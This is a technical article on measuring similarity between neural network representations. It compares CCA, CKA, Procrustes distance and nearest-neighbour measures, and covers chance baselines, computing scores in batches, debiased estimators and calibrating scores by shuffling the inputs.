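Flexible maps can match representations that have nothing in common. Suppose two layers have 50 units each, and every unit's output is independent Gaussian noise. With n inputs, each unit's centred outputs form a vector with a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The 50 units of one layer span 50 of those dimensions, so a regression on them explains, on average, 50/(n − 1) of the variance of a unit in the other layer. This gives an R² of 0.51 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 1,000.

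The mean squared canonical correlation has the same average value when the two layers have equal width. When the width reaches n − 1, the fit is always perfect. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem on wide layers covers this case.

Comparing the representations without fitting a map doesn't remove chance similarity. For the same noise, linear CKA averages about 0.33 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 1,000. Restricting the map to a rotation doesn't reduce chance similarity much. With 1,000 inputs, Procrustes similarity and the mean canonical correlation both average about 0.19. Unlike Procrustes, CCA can also rescale directions, but this makes little difference here because the noise has nearly equal variance in all directions.

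CKA is less prone than CCA to chance matches when variance is concentrated in a few directions, as it usually is in trained networks. Its chance level then depends on the effective number of dimensions rather than the number of units. For two unrelated layers of 512 units and 2,000 inputs, the mean squared canonical correlation averages 0.26, while linear CKA averages about 0.01 if each layer has an effective dimension of 20. CCA's average is higher because it scales up hundreds of small directions to count as much as the large ones, and each of them can match by chance.

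### What the remedies require

The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. Cutting the two 512-unit layers to 50 dimensions each with principal component analysis lowers the chance level of the mean squared canonical correlation from 0.26 to 0.025. However, principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, so it may discard a low-variance direction that both networks share.

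A ridge penalty keeps all the directions but discourages the large weights needed to use low-variance ones. The researcher has to choose the penalty strength κ, and the right value depends on the scale of the activations and the number of inputs. The eigenvalues λᵢ in this report are sums over inputs, so with ten times as many inputs they are about ten times larger, and the same κ has much less effect.

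A researcher can check directly for overfitting by fitting the map on some inputs and scoring it on others. When a map from 50 noise units to another noise unit is fitted on 100 inputs, R² is 0.51 on those inputs but about −1 on new ones. A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. The test inputs must be independent of those used for fitting. If neighbouring frames of one video fall on both sides of the split, an overfitted map can still score well.

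Researchers can also choose κ by cross-validation on held-out inputs. Kornblith and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on sample size. With more inputs, a weaker penalty works best, so the measure itself changes with the size of the dataset.

CCA produces a list of correlations, so the user must also choose how to reduce them to one number. Researchers use the mean, the mean square or the largest correlation, and these measure different things. If two 50-dimensional representations share one direction exactly and nothing else, the largest correlation is 1 and the mean is 0.02, provided there are enough inputs to make chance matches negligible.

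The largest correlation is also the most affected by noise. With 50 noise units in each layer and 1,000 inputs, the largest correlation is a little over 0.4, while the mean correlation is 0.19 and the mean squared correlation is 0.05. Yoon and colleagues, who report the largest correlation as their CCA score, got about 0.5 for unrelated images and text. Adding units to either representation can raise or lower the mean, but it can never lower the largest correlation, because the previous best pair of weighted sums is still available.

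### A continuous path from CCA to CKA

The ridge penalty connects the two classes of measure. Kornblith and colleagues studied the canonical ridge, a version of CCA that penalises large weights on both sides. With suitable normalisation, and the same penalty κ for both representations, its score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ aᵢ²) √(Σⱼ bⱼ²)), where aᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) and bⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ)

As before, uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal directions of X and Y, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their eigenvalues. If κ is 0, every aᵢ and bⱼ is 1, and for layers of equal width the score is the mean squared canonical correlation. If κ is very large, aᵢ is close to λᵢ/κ and bⱼ to μⱼ/κ. The κ's in the numerator and denominator then cancel, which leaves linear CKA.

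For the four points, the score falls smoothly as the penalty grows:

| Penalty κ | Score for X and Y |
|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.68 |
| No limit (linear CKA) | 0.62 |

There is no point on this path where a measure switches from comparing the representations as they are to fitting a map between them. Linear regression belongs to the same family, because with no penalty on Y and an unlimited penalty on X, the measure becomes the R² for predicting X from Y once it is normalised differently.

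We can also compute CCA without fitting a map between the two networks. We first whiten each representation separately, rescaling its principal directions to equal variance. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA between the whitened representations equals the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a factor that depends only on the two widths. CCA therefore also compares two Gram matrices, computed after whitening. For regression, we whiten only the representation used to predict the other.

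### Procrustes distance fits both descriptions

Procrustes comparison looks like a clear case of a fitted measure, since it searches for the best rotation. But Harvey and colleagues prove that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, which compares two Gram matrices directly and involves no search. The Bures distance comes from quantum information theory, where physicists use it to measure how easily one can tell two quantum states apart. For Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, it is

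B(K, L) = √(tr K + tr L − 2 tr[(K^(1/2) L K^(1/2))^(1/2)])

The Procrustes distance is √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗), so we can compare the two formulas term by term. The trace of K is the sum of the squared entries of X, which is ‖X‖², and the trace of L is likewise ‖Y‖². In the last term, K^(1/2) L K^(1/2) is K^(1/2)Y multiplied by its own transpose, so the trace of its square root is the sum of the singular values of K^(1/2)Y. K^(1/2)Y has the same nonzero singular values as XᵀY, because the squares of both sets are the nonzero eigenvalues of YᵀKY = YᵀXXᵀY. Their sum is therefore ‖XᵀY‖∗.

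In the four-point example, K has eigenvalues 16 and 4, and L has eigenvalues 16 and 36 along the same directions. The last trace in the Bures formula is therefore √(16 × 16) + √(4 × 36) = 28. Since K and L have traces 20 and 52, the Bures distance is √(20 + 52 − 2 × 28) = 4, the same as the Procrustes distance in the first section.

The equality holds because all representations X with the same Gram matrix K are rotations or reflections of one another. The Bures distance is the smallest distance between any representation with Gram matrix K and any with Gram matrix L, so searching over rotations and reflections finds the same minimum.

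Harvey and colleagues think that this double interpretation may be special to the Procrustes and Bures distances, but CKA has a weaker version of it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that ‖XᵀY‖, the square root of CKA's numerator, is the maximum of tr(YᵀXW) over all matrices W whose squared entries add up to 1. For the four points, the best W is diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.6, and the maximum is 16 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.6 = 20, whose square is the numerator, 400. This W puts the most weight on the directions where the representations already have the largest covariance, rather than aligning them as a rotation does.

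Two measures that compare representations without fitting a map can still give quite different scores. CKA and the normalised Bures similarity, which equals Procrustes similarity, both compare Gram matrices as they are. For the four points they give 0.62 and 0.87, and Harvey and colleagues found that they could differ by a factor of two or three. CKA treats the two Gram matrices as points in flat space, while the Bures distance uses a curved geometry suited to matrices without negative eigenvalues.

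It is more useful to ask which differences the permitted map can remove than whether the measure fits a map. Counting the map's free parameters doesn't answer this. For two layers of 512 units, an arbitrary linear map has 262,144 free parameters, only about twice the 130,816 of a rotation. But it can turn a direction with almost no variance into the one with the most, whereas a rotation can't change the variance of any direction relative to the others.

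### How flexible should the map be?

To compare what a downstream model could recover from two representations, the permitted map should match what that model can do. CCA suits a linear classifier with ample data and weights of any size, but a ridge penalty, which GULP uses, is more realistic when data are limited. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, GULP fits a ridge regression to each representation and takes the largest expected difference between their predictions, over all targets of limited size. With no penalty, GULP depends only on the mean squared canonical correlation and the two widths. If the downstream model is the rest of a particular network, stitching directly tests what it can recover.

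A linear map also suits questions about whether two networks compute the same thing in different coordinates. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested whether two models solve a task by the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They made altered copies of each model by changing parts that don't affect how it solves the task, and checked whether a copy's representations were closer to those of its original or to those of the other model. They measured closeness by how well a linear map could turn one representation into the other and back. If the two models use the same algorithm, a copy should be closer to the other model about half the time.

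Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 versions of each. Their score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for models the test cannot tell apart. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those and the two that count. So even with the flexibility of a linear map, the test could distinguish some successful models from others. The design also reduces the problem of chance similarity, because inflating both comparisons equally doesn't change which model is closer.

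A rigid comparison is better when the question is about geometry that two networks already share. If a later step uses distances between activations, such as image search or clustering, stretching an axis changes its results, so the measure should detect the stretch. A rigid comparison also suits tests of whether separately trained vision and language models have converged. A fitted map learns from image-caption pairs, which neither model had in training, so some of the measured agreement may come from the pairing. Testing the map on held-out pairs can rule out overfitting, but it can't show that the agreement existed before the fit.

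A less flexible map can work better, even for a practical task such as translation. Kornblith and colleagues cite work by Smith and colleagues, who aligned word representations from different languages and found that a Procrustes rotation did better than CCA.

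## Can the measure be computed in batches without changing the answer?

A measure that suits the question may still take too much time or memory to compute on a large set of inputs. Huh and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both discuss this under the heading "batchable", which they define only as feasible to compute in a reasonable time. Their definition doesn't address whether scores from batches, meaning small subsets of the inputs, approach the full-data score as the number of batches grows. A measure can run quickly on batches of 1,000 inputs and still converge to a different score from the one all the inputs would give.

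### Linear measures add up exactly

Linear CKA, CCA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance depend only on covariances, as the second section showed, and so does linear regression. The three matrices they need, XᵀX, YᵀY and XᵀY, are sums with one term per input. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two networks' raw activations for input i, written as columns, and x̄ and ȳ are their means, then after centring

XᵀY = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢᵀ − n x̄ȳᵀ

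A program can read the inputs one batch at a time, add each batch's products and sums to running totals, throw the activations away and compute the score at the end. Apart from rounding, the result equals the full-data score for any batch size.

Suppose we split the four points from the first section into a batch with (2, 1) and (2, −1) and a batch with the other two. Each batch adds 8 and 6 to the diagonal of XᵀY, which gives the same 16 and 12 as before, and linear CKA is still 0.62. If we instead compute CKA within each batch and average the two scores, we get 1. Centring puts the representations of two inputs at equal distances on either side of their mean, so CKA is 1 for any two networks given two inputs, unless either network maps both inputs to the same point.

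The running totals take little memory unless the layers are very wide. A convolutional layer with 160 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 163,840 units if each combination of channel and position counts as one. With four bytes per number, the tables need this much memory:

| Table | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| XᵀY, layers of 512 units | 0.001 GB | 0.001 GB |
| XᵀY, layers of 163,840 units | 107 GB | 107 GB |
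| Gram matrix, any width | 0.4 GB | 4,000 GB |

For wide layers and a moderate number of inputs, the Gram matrix is the better choice. It is a sum over units, just as the covariances are sums over inputs, so a program can build it a few channels at a time. Both tables are too large for memory only when the layers are wide and there are many inputs.

Averaging CCA over batches works badly because small batches inflate the score. As the previous section showed, the mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers of p units averages p/(n − 1) over n inputs. For 512 units, that is 0.01 with 50,000 inputs but 0.51 in a batch of 1,000. Soares and colleagues left SVCCA and PWCCA out of their batch experiments because the scores varied from batch to batch and the computation sometimes failed. Their layers had only 512 or 768 units, so they could have accumulated the covariances over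 all the inputs instead of computing CCA on small batches.

### Kernel measures need every pair of inputs

An RBF kernel doesn't allow this shortcut, because the exponential of a distance between two inputs can't be written as a finite sum of products with one factor per input. CKA with such a kernel needs all n² entries of each kernel matrix, but not all at once. A program can load two batches at a time, compute the block of entries between them and add it to running totals, keeping only those totals and the sum of each row, which is needed for centring. This gives the exact answer with little memory, but the time grows with the square of n. For a million inputs and layers of 1,000 units, the kernels take about 10¹⁵ multiplications. A current graphics processor can do that in minutes for one pair of layers, but a study may have thousands of pairs.

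The alternative is to estimate the score from batches, and for this it helps to look at HSIC, the unnormalised quantity inside CKA. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, used it to choose which features of a dataset best predict its labels. For kernels k and l they write it as

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] − 2 E[Eₓ′k(x, x′) · Eᵧ′l(y, y′)]

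Here (x, y) and (x′, y′) are the two networks' activations for two independently drawn inputs, E is an average over such draws, and the inner averages in the last term run over the second input alone. Each term averages the product of a similarity in one network and a similarity in the other. The two similarities come from the same pair of inputs in the first term, from two separate pairs in the second, and from two pairs that share one input in the third. If the representations are independent, the choice of pairs doesn't affect the average, so the three averages are equal and HSIC is 0.

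The usual estimate from n inputs is tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², where K and L are the kernel matrices and H is the centring matrix. It includes the products KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ, which compare each input with itself. With a linear kernel, these are products of squared lengths, so they are never negative, even when the two networks are unrelated. For the four points, they contribute 260 of the 400 in CKA's numerator.

Song and colleagues remove this bias by setting the diagonals of both matrices to zero and adjusting the remaining terms. If K̃ and L̃ are the matrices with zero diagonals, the estimate is

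HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The term 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all the entries of K̃, and 1ᵀK̃L̃1 multiplies each input's row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃ and adds up the products. The formula is equivalent to an average over all sets of four different inputs, so it needs at least four inputs. Studies of neural networks usually cite the longer journal version, *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012).

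For X and Y, tr(K̃L̃) is 140, the entries of K̃ and L̃ sum to −20 and −52, and 1ᵀK̃L̃1 is 260. This gives

HSIC₁ = (140 + 1040/6 − 260)/4 = 13.3

The same formula gives 34.7 for X with itself and 162.7 for Y with itself, so the CKA built from these estimates is 13.3/√(34.7 × 162.7), or 0.18, compared with 0.62 for ordinary CKA. Ordinary CKA describes these four inputs, while the corrected version estimates the score for the population they came from, and four inputs are very few for such an estimate. The corrected score can be negative because HSIC₁ averages 0 for unrelated representations and is therefore sometimes below 0.

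*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) notes that the usual estimate has a bias of order 1/n and that the unbiased estimate takes the same amount of computation. The bias grows with the width of the layers, but it shrinks faster than the random error, which falls as 1/√n, so with enough inputs it matters little in a single full-data score. With a linear kernel, the unbiased estimate can be streamed too. Once the data are centred, it needs only running totals of products of the inputs' squared lengths in addition to what the usual estimate needs.

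### Averaging the numerator and denominator separately

Averaging CKA scores over many batches reduces the random error but not the bias caused by small batches. For the two unrelated layers of 50 noise units in the previous section, linear CKA averaged 0.33 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 1,000. If we split 1,000 inputs into ten batches of 100 and average the ten scores, we get about 0.33, however often we reshuffle and repeat.

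Switching to the unbiased HSIC isn't enough, because CKA is a ratio, and an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. If one batch has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 2, and another has 9 and 10, the average of the two ratios is 0.70, while the ratio of the averages is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved both problems with minibatch CKA. For each batch b, they compute the unbiased HSIC between the two layers and of each layer with itself, then average each of the three quantities over batches before dividing:

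CKA = mean_b HSIC₁(K_b, L_b) / √(mean_b HSIC₁(K_b, K_b) × mean_b HSIC₁(L_b, L_b))

"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" computed centered kernel alignment (CKA) in batches because it compared every pair of layers in very wide and very deep convolutional networks, where holding the activations for the whole dataset in memory was difficult. It used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, reshuffling each time. For 10,000 images, any two have a 2.6% chance of landing in the same batch on each pass, so ten passes compare only about 23% of all image pairs.

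The proof that this converges relies on HSIC₁ being an average over sets of four inputs. In a random division into batches, every set of four has the same chance of landing in the same batch, so the expected average over batches is exactly the full-data HSIC₁. As the number of random divisions grows, the observed average converges to that value, and the ratio therefore converges to its own full-data value.

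This argument holds only if the batches are random and no batch contains the same input twice. If the images are stored class by class and nobody shuffles them, most batches will hold a single class, and the score will hardly reflect the differences between classes. A repeated input would bring back comparisons of an input with itself. With an RBF kernel, the bandwidth must also stay the same across batches rather than being set to each batch's median distance. Minibatch CKA converges to the unbiased version of CKA, not the ordinary one, so anyone comparing its scores with published ones needs to check which version the other paper used.

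Similar estimators exist outside the study of neural networks. *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) describes one estimator that averages the unbiased HSIC over blocks of data and another that samples sets of four inputs directly.

### A smaller batch has different neighbours

Nearest-neighbour measures take little compute on a batch, but batching changes what they measure. Huh and colleagues define mutual k-NN on a batch, and used 10 neighbours among 1,000 images to compare vision models and 10 among 1,024 image-caption pairs to compare vision with language. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs, but the nearest 0.001% of a million. In a random batch of 1,024 from that million, an input's tenth-nearest neighbour would typically rank near 10,000th in the full set.

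Averaging over more batches makes the score more stable, but the average converges to the expected score for a batch of that size. Raising k in proportion to n keeps each neighbourhood the same fraction of the sample, which makes scores from different sample sizes more comparable, but the score no longer measures the smallest neighbourhoods. A program can find the exact neighbours in a large dataset without storing all the distances by comparing each input with one batch at a time and keeping the ten closest so far. As with kernels, the time grows with the square of n.

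Computing mutual k-NN in batches can change what it measures, as an experiment by Soares and colleagues shows. They used three sizes of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to compare representations of photographs with text representations of their labels. The photographs were the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 for each of 1,000 labels. On the full set, every photograph would have 49 others with the same text representation, and its ten nearest neighbours in the text would be an arbitrary choice among them. Soares and colleagues used batches of 1,000, in which a photograph shares its label with only about one other on average. Nearly all of its ten neighbours therefore have other labels, so mutual k-NN mainly measures whether related labels, such as two breeds of dog, are close together in both representations. This is a sensible thing to measure, but the batched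 score doesn't approximate the full-data score.

Huh and colleagues mark mutual k-NN as batchable, but not edit distance or longest common subsequence, the two measures that compare ordered lists of neighbours. They give no reason beyond their definition of batchable, so the difference must be in how much computation the measures need. Mutual k-NN only has to count shared neighbours, while the standard methods for the other two fill in a table with k² entries for every input. That is only 100 steps per input when k = 10, but about a million per input, and a billion for the batch, when k is near 1,024. These steps also depend on one another, which makes them hard to run in parallel.

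The mark is harder to justify for the common subsequence. No input appears twice in a neighbour list, so the problem reduces to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of ranks, which takes about k log k steps. If "batchable" means converging to the full-data score, mutual k-NN should lose its mark as well, because all three measures depend on which inputs are in the batch.

### Sampling triplets instead of batches

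Some measures are plain averages over small groups of inputs, so random sampling estimates them without bias. One is the triplet similarity index (TSI) from the first section, which measures how often two networks agree on whether input A is closer to B than to C. Soares and colleagues also define a quadruplet similarity index (QSI), which is based on whether A is closer to B than C is to D, for four different inputs.

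The TSI and QSI can disagree. Suppose one network places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and another places them at 0, 1, 100 and 101. Ranking the other three inputs by their distance from any one input gives the same order in both networks, so the TSI is 1. But the last two inputs are twice as far apart as the first two in one network, and equally far apart in the other. Of the three ways to split the four inputs into two pairs and compare the distances within them, only one gives the same result in both networks, so the QSI is 1/3.

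Checking every triplet of n inputs takes time proportional to n³, and checking every quadruplet n⁴. Soares and colleagues reduce both to n² log n with a fast algorithm for Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. With 10,000 inputs, n² log n is a little over a billion, compared with a trillion for n³. For the TSI, they rank the other inputs by their distance from each input in turn, in both networks, and count the disagreements while sorting. This needs memory for only one input's distances at a time, whereas the exact QSI needs all the pairwise distances at once.

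For larger datasets, they draw triplets or quadruplets at random and report the share that agree. To be within ε of the full-data score with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

triplets, rounded up. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, m is 18,445. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample is enough for ten thousand images or a billion. Averaging exact TSI scores over random batches also works, but triplets from one batch share inputs, which makes the guarantee weaker.

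Soares and colleagues tested the estimates on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, comparing a vision transformer before and after training. With batches of 100, averaging per-batch scores gave errors between 0.01 and 0.1 for the established measures. Batches of 1,000 reduced the errors, but those of mutual k-NN and CKNNA stayed high and stopped falling with more batches. This is expected with k = 10, because ten neighbours are 1% of each batch but 0.1% of the full set. Minibatch CKA was more accurate than averaged CKA, and the sampled TSI and QSI were more accurate still, by orders of magnitude according to Soares and colleagues.

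They gave the TSI and QSI one sample for every pair of inputs the other measures used, so ten batches of 1,000 inputs correspond to ten million triplets. With that many samples, the formula guarantees an error below 0.0005 with 95% probability. But the comparison is less favourable to the new indices than it looks. TSI scores for real networks mostly lie between 0.5 and 1, so an error of 0.01 is a larger part of their usable range than for a measure that starts near 0. More importantly, the transformer's representation had 512 units and the CKA was linear, so running totals would have given the exact CKA from a single pass over the images.

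The same applies to the CLIP experiment, where the TSI and QSI rose with each increase in model size but minibatch CKA fell from the medium model to the large one. Soares and colleagues link the fall to the change in width from 512 to 768 units. But they estimated CKA from ten batches of 1,000, which cover at most a fifth of the 50,000 photographs. An exact computation would have ruled out sampling error.

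Sampling more triplets brings the estimate closer to the exact TSI for the dataset, but the dataset's inputs are usually a sample themselves, and more triplets don't reduce the error from sampling the inputs. Soares and colleagues give a second bound for that error, which does depend on the number of inputs, n. With 10,000 independently drawn inputs, the exact TSI is within 0.024 of its population value with 95% probability.

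## Can scores be compared between models of different width and depth?

Comparing scores between models of different sizes can mislead, even if each score is computed exactly on all the inputs. A measure's null baseline is the average score it gives to two unrelated representations. Ideally this would be zero for every pair of models, or at least the same for all of them. Soares and colleagues include a fixed baseline among their criteria, but the checklists by Huh and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues don't cover the null baseline. For CKA and several other measures, the baseline grows with the width of the layers, and reporting only the best-matching layers raises it further in deep models. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations become no more alike.

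### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose two layers have d₁ and d₂ units, and every unit's output is independent noise with variance 1. The true covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is 0, but an estimate from n inputs will be slightly above or below 0. The numerator of linear CKA adds up the squares of these estimates, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that each square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ pairs of units, so the expected total is

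d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

If the layers are narrow compared with n, CKA's denominator is about √(d₁d₂). The null baseline is then about √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), or roughly width over sample size. In wider layers, sampling error increases the denominator too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give a formula that covers both cases when n and the widths are large:

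null baseline of linear CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂))

Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. The widths don't enter into it. For 1,024 inputs and noise in both layers, the two baselines are:

| Width of both layers | Linear CKA | Mutual k-NN, k = 10 |
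|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The baseline of mutual k-NN still depends on the number of inputs, which matters when a study compares scores across datasets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fourteen scientific datasets with between 123 and 10,000 paired samples. With k = 10, the baseline falls from about 0.08 on the smallest to 0.001 on the largest.

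In simulations with noise, Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes similarity also rises with width. RSA stays near zero because its correlation subtracts the average distance from each list of distances before comparing them. The mean canonical correlation peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs, n, and then falls, because at most n − 1 of the correlations can be above zero while the formula divides their sum by the width. SVCCA hardly changes with width if it always keeps the same small number of components.

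In trained layers, CKA's chance level depends on effective dimension rather than width, and Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for it. They keep both representations as they are but randomly shuffle which input in one goes with which input in the other. If K and L are the two centred Gram matrices, the sum of the products of their entries averages tr K × tr L/(n − 1) over all shuffles. Dividing by ‖K‖ ‖L‖ gives

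average CKA after shuffling = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

where D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers, the measure of effective dimension from the second section. For the four points X and Y, the participation ratios are 1.47 and 1.74, so the baseline is 0.53. Their linear CKA of 0.62 is therefore only a little higher than a random pairing of the inputs would give.

Width also inflates the scores of representations that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the units in two layers each combine a shared signal with independent noise, then for a fixed number of inputs, linear CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true CKA. In very wide layers of this kind, all the inputs have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two Gram matrices are similar. If the true CKA is 0.25, the score on 1,024 inputs is about 0.37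 for two layers of 192 units and about 0.92 for two layers of 8,192 units.

### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model. Many studies, including Huh and colleagues', therefore compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. Even if every pair scored the same on average, chance variation would tend to make the highest of 2,304 scores larger than the highest of 144.

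Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores have mean μ and their upper tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M pairs is at most

μ + 3σ√(ln M)

The highest score between two models tends to rise with the number of layer pairs compared, even if neighbouring layers have similar scores. In simulated pairs of models with independent noise in every layer, the highest CKA rose as depth increased from 2 layers to 128, which raised the number of layer pairs from 4 to 16,384. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, that increase would move the expected maximum from about one standard deviation above the mean to about four.

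Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA, which uses the unbiased HSIC estimator from the previous section, has a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) over random shuffles. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.0014, so even four standard deviations add less than 0.01 to the score. For ordinary CKA, the bigger problem is that the layers of one model have different null baselines. A search over more layers is more likely to include one with a high effective dimension, whose score would be high even by chance.

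### Correcting CKA itself

Debiased CKA averages zero for unrelated representations of any width. Statisticians proposed a similar correction in 2008 for the RV coefficient, an older statistic that is the same as linear CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) argued that neuroscientists need the correction because brain recordings often have more measured units than inputs. They compared a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Debiased CKA stayed at zero, while ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns. The formula above gives an increase from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range.

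Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. The scans had an average of 997 measurement points in the primary visual cortex, but only 112 in one of the areas that respond to faces. If both areas contained pure noise, this difference would make the visual cortex score about twice as high as the face area against the same network layer. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real scans than for scans with the image order shuffled, and for magnetic recordings of brain activity, shuffling did not change it. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans. It also showed early visual areas matching early network layers and later areas matching later ones, a known pattern that ordinary CKA had not shown.

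Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled brain scans scored differently from random numbers, and suggested that ordinary CKA depends partly on the typical structure of brain data. The formula from Shi and colleagues gives a simpler explanation. Shuffling doesn't change a representation's effective dimension, and real scans have a lower one than independent noise, so shuffled scans score lower.

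Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited sample of inputs, but not for having a limited sample of units, as in electrode recordings. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity of the full populations, by a factor of about

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. Suppose two populations are perfectly aligned, each has an effective dimension of 300, and we record 200 units from each. Debiased CKA will be about 0.40 instead of 1, even with unlimited inputs. The correction by Chun and colleagues leaves out the terms in the denominator that pair a unit with itself, just as the unbiased HSIC leaves out terms that pair an input with itself.

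To test the correction, the researchers split the electrodes in one region of a monkey's brain into two groups. Both groups sample the same population, so the true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA fell well short of 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for an intermediate area and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex. Networks also matched the inferior temporal cortex less well than the primary visual cortex, but the match between monkeys fell by a similar factor.

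This correction is less suitable for artificial networks, where a researcher can record every unit in a layer. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with a shared signal, the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, probably because the correction treats noise confined to single units as a sampling effect and removes it.

### Calibrating any measure by shuffling

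Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the null baseline by shuffling the data, which works for any measure. For two layers X and Y, their procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random, leave X alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times; they used between 200 and 500 shuffles.
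3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Compute the calibrated score:

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

Here s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A calibrated score of 0 means the original score was no higher than the threshold, and a perfect score remains 1. The shuffles also give a p-value of (1 + n)/(K + 1), where n is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s.

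Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks but keeps everything else about each representation, including its width and effective dimension. X and Y have four points each, so there are only 24 possible pairings and we can check them all. Half of them give a linear CKA of 0.62 or more, so the p-value is 0.5 and the calibrated score is 0.

A high baseline leaves less room for the score to rise, and dividing by s_max − τ corrects for this. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the scores were 0.37 and 0.92 and the null baselines were 0.16 and 0.89. Subtracting the baselines alone would give 0.21 and 0.03, which wrongly suggests that the wider layers are less alike. Dividing these differences by 0.84 and 0.11, the distances from the baselines to the maximum score of 1, brings both to about 0.25. Calibrated scores are slightly lower because τ is slightly higher than the average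 shuffled score.

If a study reports the highest score over all layer pairs, the shuffled data must go through the same search. For each shuffle, Gröger and colleagues apply the same reordering to every layer of the second model, compute the scores of all layer pairs, and keep the highest. These maxima then replace the shuffled scores in steps 3 and 4. Using one reordering for all layers preserves the correlations between them. In the simulated models, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave higher scores to deeper models, but calibrating the maximum itself did not.

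Shuffling adds little computation for most measures, because it only rearranges a Gram matrix or a list of neighbours that the program has already computed. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took an extra 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an older graphics card. Procrustes and CCA take longer because they need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

The procedure assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing of them would be equally likely if the two networks were unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video, break this assumption. Shuffling them individually destroys the similarity within each group as well as the link between the networks, so the threshold may be too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data, such as moving whole groups.

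### Do larger vision and language models still agree more?

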